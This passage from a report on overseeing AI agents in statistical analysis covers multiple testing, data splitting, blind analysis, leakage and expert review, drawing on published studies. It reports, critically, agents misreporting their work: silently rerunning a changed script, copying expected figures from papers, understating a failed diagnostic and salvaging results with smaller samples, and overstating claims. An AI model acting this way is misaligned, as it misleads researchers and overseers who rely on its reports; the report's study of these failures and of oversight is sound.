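Now let the agent try 10 independent specifications per hypothesis and keep any hypothesis for which at least one is significant. The chance that a false hypothesis gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which gives 36 false findings. There are only 10 true ones to find, so at most 22% of its findings are true. If the researcher then tests each survivor once on fresh data, 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones pass:

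| Procedure | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test each | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Any of 10 specifications significant | at most 10 | 36 | at most 22% |
| Then one test on fresh data | 8 | 1.8 | 82% |
| The same, in the predicted direction only | 8 | 0.9 | 90% |

The improvement in the last row takes almost no extra work. When there is no effect, half of the significant results point in each direction, so a plan that states the direction in advance halves the false findings.

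The example treats the specifications as independent, but real ones are correlated. If the 10 specifications behaved like three independent ones, about 13 false hypotheses would survive the search, and 44% of all the surviving hypotheses would be true. The share of hypotheses that are true to begin with matters even more. If only one of the 100 were true, only about 29% of the findings that passed the fresh test would be true. The example also assumes that the fresh test has 80% power and that chance is the only source of error.

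### What splitting costs

Data that the researcher holds back can't help the agent to explore, and data that the agent has explored can't serve in the final test. Suppose a test on the whole dataset would have 80% power:

| Share of data held out | Power of the final test |
|---|---|
| 80% | 71% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 20% | 24% |

With an even split, the 100 hypotheses would yield about 5 true findings instead of 8, and 74% of the findings would be true instead of 82%. The researcher would need twice as many patients to recover the lost power. The exploratory half also gives noisier leads, so the agent may miss some effects.

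Splitting the data reduces power much less when data are plentiful. A test with 99% power on the full dataset still has about 86% on half of it. A group with 40,000 patients can probably split them and still have enough in each half, unless the outcome is rare. With 200 patients, both halves may be too small to use.

### Blind analysis and simulated data

Physicists often have data that they can't easily collect again, and many of them hide the answer from themselves during the analysis instead of hiding the dataset. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces this practice in particle physics to Luis Alvarez. A group had claimed to discover free quarks after making several corrections to the raw data and deciding which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

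One technique is the hidden signal box, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* illustrates with the search for a rare particle decay. The physicists knew where the decay would show up in their measurements and hid all events in that region until they had fixed the selection rules and the background estimate. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists can tune their methods before then, using simulated data or real events from neighbouring regions.

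*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) applies this to agents. An agent has up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis on simulated data. The evaluators then freeze its code and run it offline on many other simulated datasets. Each dataset has a different true value that only the evaluators know, so a method that happens to suit one value will fail on the others.

Researchers in other fields can simulate data too, for example by creating artificial patients with a known effect and checking that the agent's script recovers it. This finds mistakes in the script, but it can't confirm a claim about real patients. Even in physics, where simulations are unusually detailed, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) warn in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that an inaccurate simulation can bias every later step and lead to false discoveries.

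The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis in a 2015 essay, according to Stanford News (2015). Blind analysis requires a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who designs the analysis, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*. In a clinical trial, the data manager could shuffle the treatment labels and give the file to an AI agent acting as the analyst. The agent could decide how to handle missing values, outliers and covariates without learning which choice favours the drug. The final test then uses every patient, so it loses no power. But the agent can't discover a treatment effect in shuffled data, so this works only when the researcher already knows the question and needs help with the method.

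*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and hide unexpected events. It also questions the evidence for bias, because the large historical shifts in some measured values coincided with large improvements in accuracy. However, *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how bias could plausibly arise when researchers look for bugs while their result disagrees with the accepted value and stop once it agrees. For AI agents, Miao and colleagues found direct evidence of bias when agents given opposite beliefs reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The case for blinding therefore seems stronger for agents than for physicists.

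Partial blinding partly answers the objection. A team can tune its methods on a small early portion of the data and exclude that portion from the final result, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). Under full blinding, the collaboration agrees to accept the result before seeing it, with an unwritten exception for changes that it would be stupid not to make. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives the hypothetical example of a dark matter search in which every candidate event occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. An obvious coding error in an AI agent's analysis would also qualify, and the researcher should then report the results from before and after the correction.

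### Using held-out data more than once

A researcher who is short of data will be tempted to check a few ideas on the held-out part, revise them and check again, but this reuse can make the held-out results misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 variables of pure noise and a random yes-or-no label, with 10,000 rows for exploration and 10,000 held out. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both parts, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was right 63% of the time on the held-out rows but 50% of the time on new data, no better than chance. The held-out score was inflated because the same rows had helped to choose the variables.

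Dwork and colleagues also offer a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of patients that a rule classifies correctly. The algorithm computes it on both parts and compares the two:

- If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, with some random noise added, it returns the exploratory average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
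- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Each answer reveals so little about the held-out data that the analyst can ask many questions before starting to fit the noise in it. In the pure-noise experiment, the algorithm prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the variables carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

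Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires a lot of data. If a researcher wants 100 answers, all within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, and allows for up to 10 disagreements, the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem put the requirement at about 14 million held-out rows. The method can work with far fewer, as it did in their experiment, but without the guarantee. It therefore suits a large database that many agents query repeatedly, and is little help to a researcher with data on 200 patients.

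For that researcher, new data are usually the best option, and they may already exist, as later rounds of NHANES do. If the researcher has to collect them, the study should recruit more patients than the exploratory estimate implies. The agent picked out that effect partly because it looked large, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### Leaks from files and from training

Held-out data also lose their value if the agent can read them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train the smallest possible network to predict positions in a board game. Its workspace included the correct answers for the test positions, so a program that returned those answers would have scored perfectly without a network. The records don't show whether any agent did this. The proposed fix is to create the test data inside the separate scoring step, so that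 no copy enters the workspace.

Withholding the file doesn't help if the model learned the data in training. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a model that learned only from the prompt would score about zero against a dataset's original labels. The language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers.

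An agent's background knowledge can compromise its analysis even if it doesn't remember individual rows. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave Claude agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. The agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. On the ten questions about specific genes, replacing gene names with meaningless codes cut accuracy without data from 87% to 27%, near chance, but barely changed accuracy with data. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different answer, the agents followed the data in 58% of runs with real gene names and 93% with codes.

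If a researcher splits a well-known public dataset such as NHANES, and the agent has read papers that analysed all of it, a hypothesis that the agent proposes from one half may be partly based on the other half. Replacing variable names with codes makes this knowledge harder to use, but it also keeps the agent from applying knowledge that it needs, such as what counts as a normal blood pressure. Data that were unreleased when the model was trained are safer, as long as the agent can't look up later papers.

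### Kosmos in radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) shows what a researcher can learn without new data. Nusrat and Nusrat compared each of three hypotheses from the agent Kosmos with a null model, an estimate of what chance alone would produce. They replaced the genes Kosmos had chosen with thousands of random genes and counted how often the random genes did as well.

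The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. This implied a positive correlation, but across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40. About 76% of 10,000 random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative. "Unsupported" seems a fairer label for this result than Nusrat and Nusrat's "false", because with only four cell lines even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of about 0.08 in a standard rank test.

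The second concerned 16 breast cancer cell lines. The activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation was expected to predict how strongly certain groups of genes responded to it. OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which 34% of random genes matched or beat. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

The third was a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, the score ranked pairs of patients correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of 5,000 random 12-gene scores did as well. But 37% of the random scores had at least as large an estimated effect on the risk of recurrence, so the 12-gene score was judged plausible but uncertain.

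Random genes are a much better comparison than zero, because many genes rise and fall together and almost any set may predict something. But the CDO1 result still has a selection problem. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes in the same data, we should expect the search to turn up a correlation of roughly 0.70. Kosmos also drew on the literature, which makes this less of a worry, but Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested all three hypotheses on datasets Kosmos had already analysed. CDO1 is a good candidate for a test on other cell lines.

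### Should agents first try to prove a claim wrong?

Fa and Culjak want agents to do this kind of testing themselves. They argue that a coding agent can run its program against tests, where each failure rules something out, but a data-analysis agent has no such tests, so trying another specification usually just adds another plausible explanation. Scientists have long known they should try to refute their own claims, but doing it properly took time they could spend on the next paper. An agent can now attack a claim as easily as it can produce one, so researchers have less excuse for skipping this step. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute it. They also want journals to require a runnable analysis, and reviewers to use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

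They cite a system called POPPER as evidence that this is feasible. It designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The system can combine e-values from successive tests and still limit the risk of a false positive, which it could not do by running ordinary tests until one succeeded. In expert comparisons, POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it works only with existing databases, and in one published error it found a significant genetic association and inferred a biological mechanism that wasn't there.

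The proposal has a cost that Fa and Culjak don't estimate: some true claims will fail too. Take the 10 true and 36 false findings that survived the agent's search. Suppose the agent makes five independent attempts to break each one and discards any that fails once. If each attempt breaks a false claim half the time and a true claim 10% of the time, the results are:

| Check after the search | True findings left | False findings left | Share true |
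|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36 | 22% |
| Five attempts to break each claim | 5.9 | 1.1 | 84% |
| One test on fresh data | 8 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Both | 4.7 | 0.06 | 99% |

The five attempts remove about as many false claims as a fresh test does, but they lose four of the ten true findings instead of two. The rates are invented, and they favour the attempts, because a chance pattern really is present in the dataset and reanalysing the same data may not expose it. If each attempt rejected false claims only as often as true ones, 10% of the time, the agent would still discard four true findings, and the share of remaining claims that are true would stay at 22%.

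Trying to refute a finding is more useful for catching errors that fresh data would repeat. In the hospital records, an agent could check whether patients on a suspect drug were sicker before they took it, or whether the drug is also associated with something it couldn't have caused, such as an injury before admission.

An agent asked to challenge a finding can also be biased. Fa and Culjak asked a second agent to find no link between vitamin D and depression, and it found none. The researcher should therefore choose the checks and decide what would count as failure before seeing their results, and someone other than the agent should apply that rule. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs and revised a belief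 after contrary evidence in only 26%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

How many true findings are worth losing to stricter checks depends on how the findings will be used. A lab that will test its top 100 compounds anyway should let the agent's criticisms lower a compound's rank without removing it, because wrongly rejecting a good compound is harder to notice than keeping a bad one. A hospital about to change its prescribing based on one pattern has more reason to require the pattern to pass every check.

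## What an expert must check at each stage of the analysis

A test on held-out data protects against chance patterns but not mistakes in the script, because the same script runs on both parts of the data. Someone also has to read the analysis itself. The most detailed evidence on where to look comes from *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) study. The researchers had an agent redo a published clinical study and compared its work with the original at every stage.

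The original study covered 7,802 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who had injections for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The researchers estimated how long eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart), how long they kept it, and how long before their vision became poor.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in three modes. In Chat, it could not run scripts on its own. In Code, it wrote and ran R or Python scripts on the user's computer. In Cowork, it had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. There were also three kinds of request. In the first, the agent received only the data and had to suggest research questions. In the second, it received descriptions of three outcomes and had to write a plan and carry it out. In the third, it received the plan as well. There were three runs of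 each combination of mode and request, 27 in total. Eighteen runs called for an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

### The question and the plan

When an agent proposes a question, the expert should identify the column in the data that measures each variable in the question. The agent proposed 18 questions about the eye patients, and two graders gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty. The more original questions were often impossible to answer. Those about ethnic disparities or withheld injections scored 2.0 for feasibility because the data lacked variables such as socioeconomic status.

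Even when a dataset has the necessary columns, it may not be able to show a cause. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe how Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyzed whether a type of health insurance led older people in China to use more outpatient care. People tended to move onto this insurance around retirement, and illness can prompt people to retire, so illness could also explain the extra care. The agent's elaborate machine-learning method could not separate the two explanations.

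The expert should next check the written plan, often called a statistical analysis plan, for permissive wording and for limits with no exact boundary. All nine plans that the agent wrote for the eye study named suitable methods but had weaknesses in the details. In one plan, the agent wrote that the number of injections "may be used" in the model, which leaves the decision open until the next script is written.

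An expert who has approved a plan still needs to read the code, because good plans did not reliably lead to good code in the study. The most precise plan specified that vision should enter the model in steps of five letters, but the agent's script sorted vision into categories and crashed. In the most detailed Cowork plan, the agent excluded the number of injections from the model, then included it in the code. The least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of cases. Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality and code quality are unrelated.

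### The cohort

The quickest way to check the cohort, the set of cases that enters the analysis, is to count it. For the first outcome, the published study had 5,978 cases. All six Chat and Code runs in which the agent wrote its own plan had 5,794, and so did one of the three Cowork runs. The code left out 184 cases because it used a strict inequality, which selected only values above a limit when it should have included the limit itself. The script ran normally, and because these runs agreed with one another, repeating the analysis would not have exposed the mistake.

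When Wu and colleagues supplied a plan with explicit criteria, seven of the eight completed runs got the right number. An expert should therefore write out each boundary ("70 or more", not "over 70") and ask for a table of how many cases remain after every filter. The expert can't rely on the agent to notice a discrepancy. In separate sessions without the data, the same model recalled the published figure of 5,978, yet its analyses still reported 5,794.

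The expert also needs to know what one row of the data represents. Wu and colleagues report 7,802 patients in their abstract but 7,802 eyes in their methods. This matters because a person's two eyes tend to be similar, so they provide less information than eyes from two people.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a 1996 survey in which the code 999,996 in the income column meant that the person had not answered. An analyst who misses this would record those people as earning almost a million. The paper that originally analyzed the survey did not explain how to treat the code, or how to make three other choices about the sample and its categories, and the sample varied by up to about 1,000 people between runs of Claude Code and Codex. Checking the smallest, largest and most common values in each column takes a few minutes and catches many problems of this kind.

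### The model

The agent used Cox regression, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. The method's main result is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups reach an outcome. In the published study, eyes reached good vision at a 43% higher rate for every five letters of better vision at the start (a hazard ratio of 1.434).

Wu and colleagues gave the agent a plan that excluded the number of injections from this model and explained why. A common reason to exclude it is that injections accumulate during treatment and partly depend on how treatment is going, so adjusting for them can distort the estimated effect of vision at the start. All eight completed runs included it anyway. The hazard ratio stayed close to 1.43 in four of them but fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in the other four, roughly halving the apparent advantage.

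| Analysis | Cases | Hazard ratio per five letters | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study | 5,978 | 1.434 | Unmet assumptions |
| Code, agent's own plan (three runs) | 5,794 | 1.44, reported as 1.075 per letter | Strict inequality, unusual unit |
| Cowork, agent's most detailed plan | 5,978 | 1.329 | Included the excluded variable |
| Chat, supplied plan (second run) | 5,978 | 1.219 | Included the excluded variable |
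| Cowork, supplied plan (second run) | 5,809 | 1.261 | Included the excluded variable, too many rows |

The three Code runs got the hazard ratio almost exactly right despite having the wrong cases, while the Chat run had the right cases but a ratio that was far off. An expert therefore needs to check both. Wu and colleagues advise experts to compare the model formula in the code with the plan line by line. They suspect that agents follow a plan's inclusions more reliably than its exclusions, so the exclusions should be checked separately.

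The agent's figure of 1.075 is the hazard ratio for one letter, while the published 1.434 is for five. Hazard ratios multiply, so the agent's ratio for five letters is 1.075^5, or about 1.44, which agrees closely with the published figure. Someone who compared 1.075 directly with 1.434 would wrongly conclude that the agent had found a much weaker effect.

In the second Cowork run, the sign of an error was a result that looked too good. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two cases will reach the outcome first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The published model had a concordance of 0.749, and the agent's had 0.867. The analysis divided each case's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval, so that variables could change over time. The agent had switched from R to Python and split the intervals too finely, producing 83,088 rows instead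 of 35,949. Nothing in the model's output revealed this mistake, so an expert would have had to check the row count or be suspicious enough of the high concordance to look for a cause.

### Diagnostics

Diagnostics test whether the data fit a model's assumptions. Cox regression assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. Wu and colleagues tested the published model and found that several key variables violated this assumption. The original code also did not account for the grouping of observations by patient, which can make estimates look more precise than they are.

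The agent repeated both flaws. In one of the original runs, it mentioned the assumption about hazard ratios in its plan but never tested it. When Wu and colleagues later explicitly asked for diagnostics, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The expert's main contribution at this stage is therefore to specify in the plan which tests to run and what to do if one fails. The flaws also limit the study as a benchmark, because an agent could match the published figures without doing the best analysis. An expert who checks an agent's work against an earlier paper faces the same problem.

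A diagnostic test is useful only if someone acts on the result. Zhu, Wang and Zhang describe a run in which the agent compared people in rural China, who gained health insurance under a new scheme, with people in cities. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, but the test showed that they were already diverging before it began (p < 0.001). In early drafts, the agent reported the failed test but understated its seriousness and tried to rescue the result by using smaller samples. The problem remained after several rounds of review, and the human in charge refused to approve the paper.

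### The text

Finally, the expert should compare each number in the report with the execution log. Most numbers in the eye study matched. In one exception, a run crashed, and the agent fixed the script, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the change, so the report did not describe the accompanying script.

Interpretation was weaker. Of 17 narrative summaries, 8 were fully satisfactory, 7 had minor issues and 2 had serious ones. In one of the summaries with serious issues, the agent concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach good vision, although the original study had found no such effect. The other came from the Cowork run with too many rows. Its code had reversed the direction of an effect, and the agent wrote that better vision at the start was "paradoxically" associated with keeping good vision for less time. When an agent describes a result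 as paradoxical, an expert should check the code before looking for a biological explanation.

### How often an agent's statements are right

A larger set of statements shows the same weakness in interpretation. Kosmos, the agent whose radiation hypotheses Nusrat and Nusrat tested, comes from the company Edison Scientific. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check them by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

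| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Synthesis statements combine results into an interpretation. They were accurate less often than data-analysis statements, a difference that chance would not easily explain (p ≈ 0.02), but with only 19 of them, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Even this range is too narrow because it treats the statements as independent. All 102 statements evaluated came from three reports that the developers had chosen as representative, and one early mistake in a report can make several later statements wrong.

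Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score for synthesis to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. The evaluators also found that Kosmos made excessively strong claims. An average report contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so at the overall error rate each narrative would have about five wrong claims. An average run also produces 42,000 lines of code, which few experts could read in full, so it makes sense to start with the claims that matter most and trace each one back to its code.

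Other models have done better on a narrower task. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the original data and code from 54 papers and asked for specific results. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. These agents mainly had to make existing code run, so the figures don't show how well they would choose a cohort or write a model formula.

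Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A person or agent checking an analysis should therefore get the data and the plan before the answer.

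### Does expert oversight work?

Zhu, Wang and Zhang tested oversight in 200 research runs on four datasets. In half, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through every stage without approval. In the other half, prewritten code handled the data and the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. The first two approvals came before the final estimates were visible. Three experts who did not know which system had produced each paper found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones.

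Part of that gap arises because the researchers counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed paper, and the unsupervised system had no way to refuse. Of the 100 supervised runs, 35 lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, yet only 16 counted as failures. Stopping bad papers is useful, but this count doesn't distinguish it from producing good ones. Judged only on whether the method was credible, supervised runs still did much better, at 65% compared with 31% for unsupervised runs.

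A smaller experiment separated the effects of human approval and prewritten code. As expected, fewer runs failed with approval (13 of 40) than without it (21 of 40), but chance could produce a difference of this size. Prewritten code made a slightly larger difference, with 11 failures in 40 runs compared with 23 in 40 without it. A team that repeats the same kind of analysis may therefore gain at least as much from a tested script as from another reviewer.

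The AI replication games tested whether experts find more errors with AI or without it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) as they liked, and some had to work entirely through ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

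| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to do so | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Major errors are those that could affect the paper's estimates. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in minor errors were not. Over-reliance on ChatGPT is one possible explanation, but the assisted teams that used it more found slightly more errors than those that used it less. Simple over-reliance would not explain that pattern, though the groups were too small to settle the matter.

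The models are now old, and current agents would surely reproduce far more than 37% of the results, but the finding about people may last longer. On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors, and human-only teams did only modestly better. Peer reviewers do little better. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training barely helped. Reading only the write-up is an even weaker check, since the experts in Miao and colleagues' study passed analyses that reached opposite conclusions. It is therefore better to ask an expert for the specific comparisons described above, such as the formula against the plan, than to ask them to "review the analysis".

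### Over-reliance and the reviewer's time

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. These reduced accuracy less for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, than for inexperienced readers, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

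People may also correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction takes extra work, as happened in an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An agent that provides a table of case counts and a link to the relevant line of code is therefore more helpful than one that fluently defends its result.

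The same research found that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its answer. An expert can do this by writing down the expected number of cases and the expected direction and rough size of each effect before opening the report. For the eye patients, anyone who had written "better vision at the start, good vision for longer" would have noticed the reversed result at once.

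These checks take time, and Wu and colleagues warn that this "verification time-tax" offsets much of the speed an agent provides. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite costs of about $365 to reproduce one economics paper and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. Both figures are close to the $500 assumed earlier for a check, but they mostly cover rerunning the original code. Writing the analysis again can take much longer. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours replicating a single 1996 paper, and an AI system did about as well. The paper recommends leaving the mechanical work to AI and having people assess the results and resolve ambiguities.

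### Errors that agents find and experts miss

Agents now find some errors that human reviewers overlook, which weakens the case for having an expert read every line. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 72 student projects that modelled data such as disease outbreaks and share prices. The agent could read and run the code. About five graduate students had already reviewed each project, and the course instructor had checked and added to their comments.

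The agent typically raised six or seven major problems per project that the human reviewers had not mentioned. Many were silent errors, such as students loading data in reverse order, assuming 365 trading days in a year when there are about 252, or testing a model on simulated data by mistake. However, the agent found only about a third of the problems the human reviewers had raised. It tended to miss unsupported conclusions, misinterpretations of statistical results and nonsensical charts. Detailed checklists changed which problems it found but did not clearly increase its overlap with the human reviewers.

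The comparison is limited because the human reviewers were mostly students, and because Lee and colleagues examined case studies in detail but did not verify every problem the agent raised, so some may have been false alarms. But more experienced reviewers show a similar pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 for finding problems in the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI surpassed them only in checking the code.

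Finding a deep error in an argument may still require a person who suspects where it is. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked versions of Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and a tool called Refine to check four published theory papers, each with a known error. None of these systems found a true error without substantial guidance. The papers contained proofs instead of data, and newer models may do better, but a specific question such as "Does this formula include any variable that the plan excludes?" is probably also more useful than "Is this correct?" when checking a data analysis.

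It is sensible to have an agent read all the code while a person concentrates on the question, the formula and the interpretation. Even an agent's review of its own work can help. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, reports that early users asked for a button that makes the tool re-examine its output sceptically, and that accuracy noticeably improved. The person should confirm each serious problem the agent reports and not treat a clean review as proof that the work is correct.

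### Widening an agent's autonomy step by step

With stepwise approval, the agent stops after the question, the plan, the cohort and the model formula, and an expert must approve each one before the agent continues. The estimates stay hidden until the formula is final, as in a blind analysis. An expert who approves only the finished report has to find every mistake at once, after seeing the result.

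The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, uses AI agents to run instruments and analyse data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging every action and requiring an operator's confirmation before any action that is irreversible or could affect stored data. The agent may adapt within approved limits during an experiment. Afterwards it can propose changes to its own instructions, but these take effect only after experts have evaluated and approved them, and the facility must be able to return to the earlier version. Approval of a step must be in a separate record, and the agent's claim that someone approved it is not enough.

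A team could start by approving every step an AI agent takes. Once the agent has handled a task well, such as updating a monthly report with the same script, the team could let it run the whole task and check a random sample. The team would go back to approving every step for anything new, such as a different outcome, data source or use for the results.

An expert needs to see many correct analyses before trusting an agent's work. If an agent makes a consequential error in a share r of its analyses, the chance that n analyses in a row are all correct is (1 − r)^n. After 20 correct analyses, an error rate as high as 14% can't be ruled out at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 5% takes about 60 correct analyses, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. These figures assume that the checks catch every error and that the analyses are independent. Six runs that lose the same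 184 cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because they share the same error.

A new model, set of instructions or mode can introduce new errors, so experts must re-establish part of their trust in the assistant. Wu and colleagues suggest testing each release on a local, unpublished dataset for which experts already have a validated analysis. They would score the plan, code and text separately, because strong performance at one stage can hide a failure at another. A team can keep a list of past errors and see which recur.

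### Overseeing without statistical training

Many people who use agents can't read a model formula, but they can catch some serious mistakes. A nurse or a sales manager may know roughly how many patients or customers there should be, what the units are, and whether an income of 999,996 is plausible. They can ask the agent for a table of exclusions, compare the numbers in the text with the log, and question any effect in an unexpected direction. They can also ask for standard diagnostics by name. Claude ran these almost every time when asked, so a checklist written by a statistician can get many of the checks done even when no statistician is present.

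People without training can't judge the answers to the harder questions. They are unlikely to know whether the number of injections belongs in the model, whether a failed diagnostic matters, or why a concordance of 0.867 should arouse suspicion. Asking the agent to explain is not enough, since it can confidently explain a result that its own mistake produced. Approving its definitions is not enough either. Zhu points out that a user who clarifies a threshold or a business term changes the analysis without testing whether the choice is statistically sound.

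An overseer who cannot read the code may miss many major errors. In the replication games, the AI-led teams found about one major error for every seven that the human-only teams found. Most of their members had research training, but they had to rely on what ChatGPT told them about the paper and the code. Such an overseer can reasonably use an agent to explore, or to repeat an analysis that an expert has already set up. If an error could cause serious harm, they need someone who can read the code. They can save that person time by having the plan, the table of case counts, the final formula and the log ready before the review.

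## Testing whether a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices

An expert can check every line of an analysis, find no mistake, and still not know whether to believe the conclusion, because another analyst could have made different, equally defensible choices and reached a different answer. Held-out data don't remove this doubt. If two ways of measuring an outcome give opposite results in one half of a dataset, they will probably do so in the other half too.

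*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured how often conclusions depend on the choices of human analysts. The researchers took one claim from each of 100 papers published between 2009 and 2018. At least five people reanalysed the original data for each claim, using whatever method they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

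All the analysts confirmed the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree about 22% of the time (0.74^5). The observed 34% is higher, which suggests that disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims, while almost any reasonable analysis would confirm the others.

Estimates of effect size varied more than conclusions did. Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% fell within 0.2. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 for the originals. The original authors may have favoured larger effects, or the reanalysts smaller ones.

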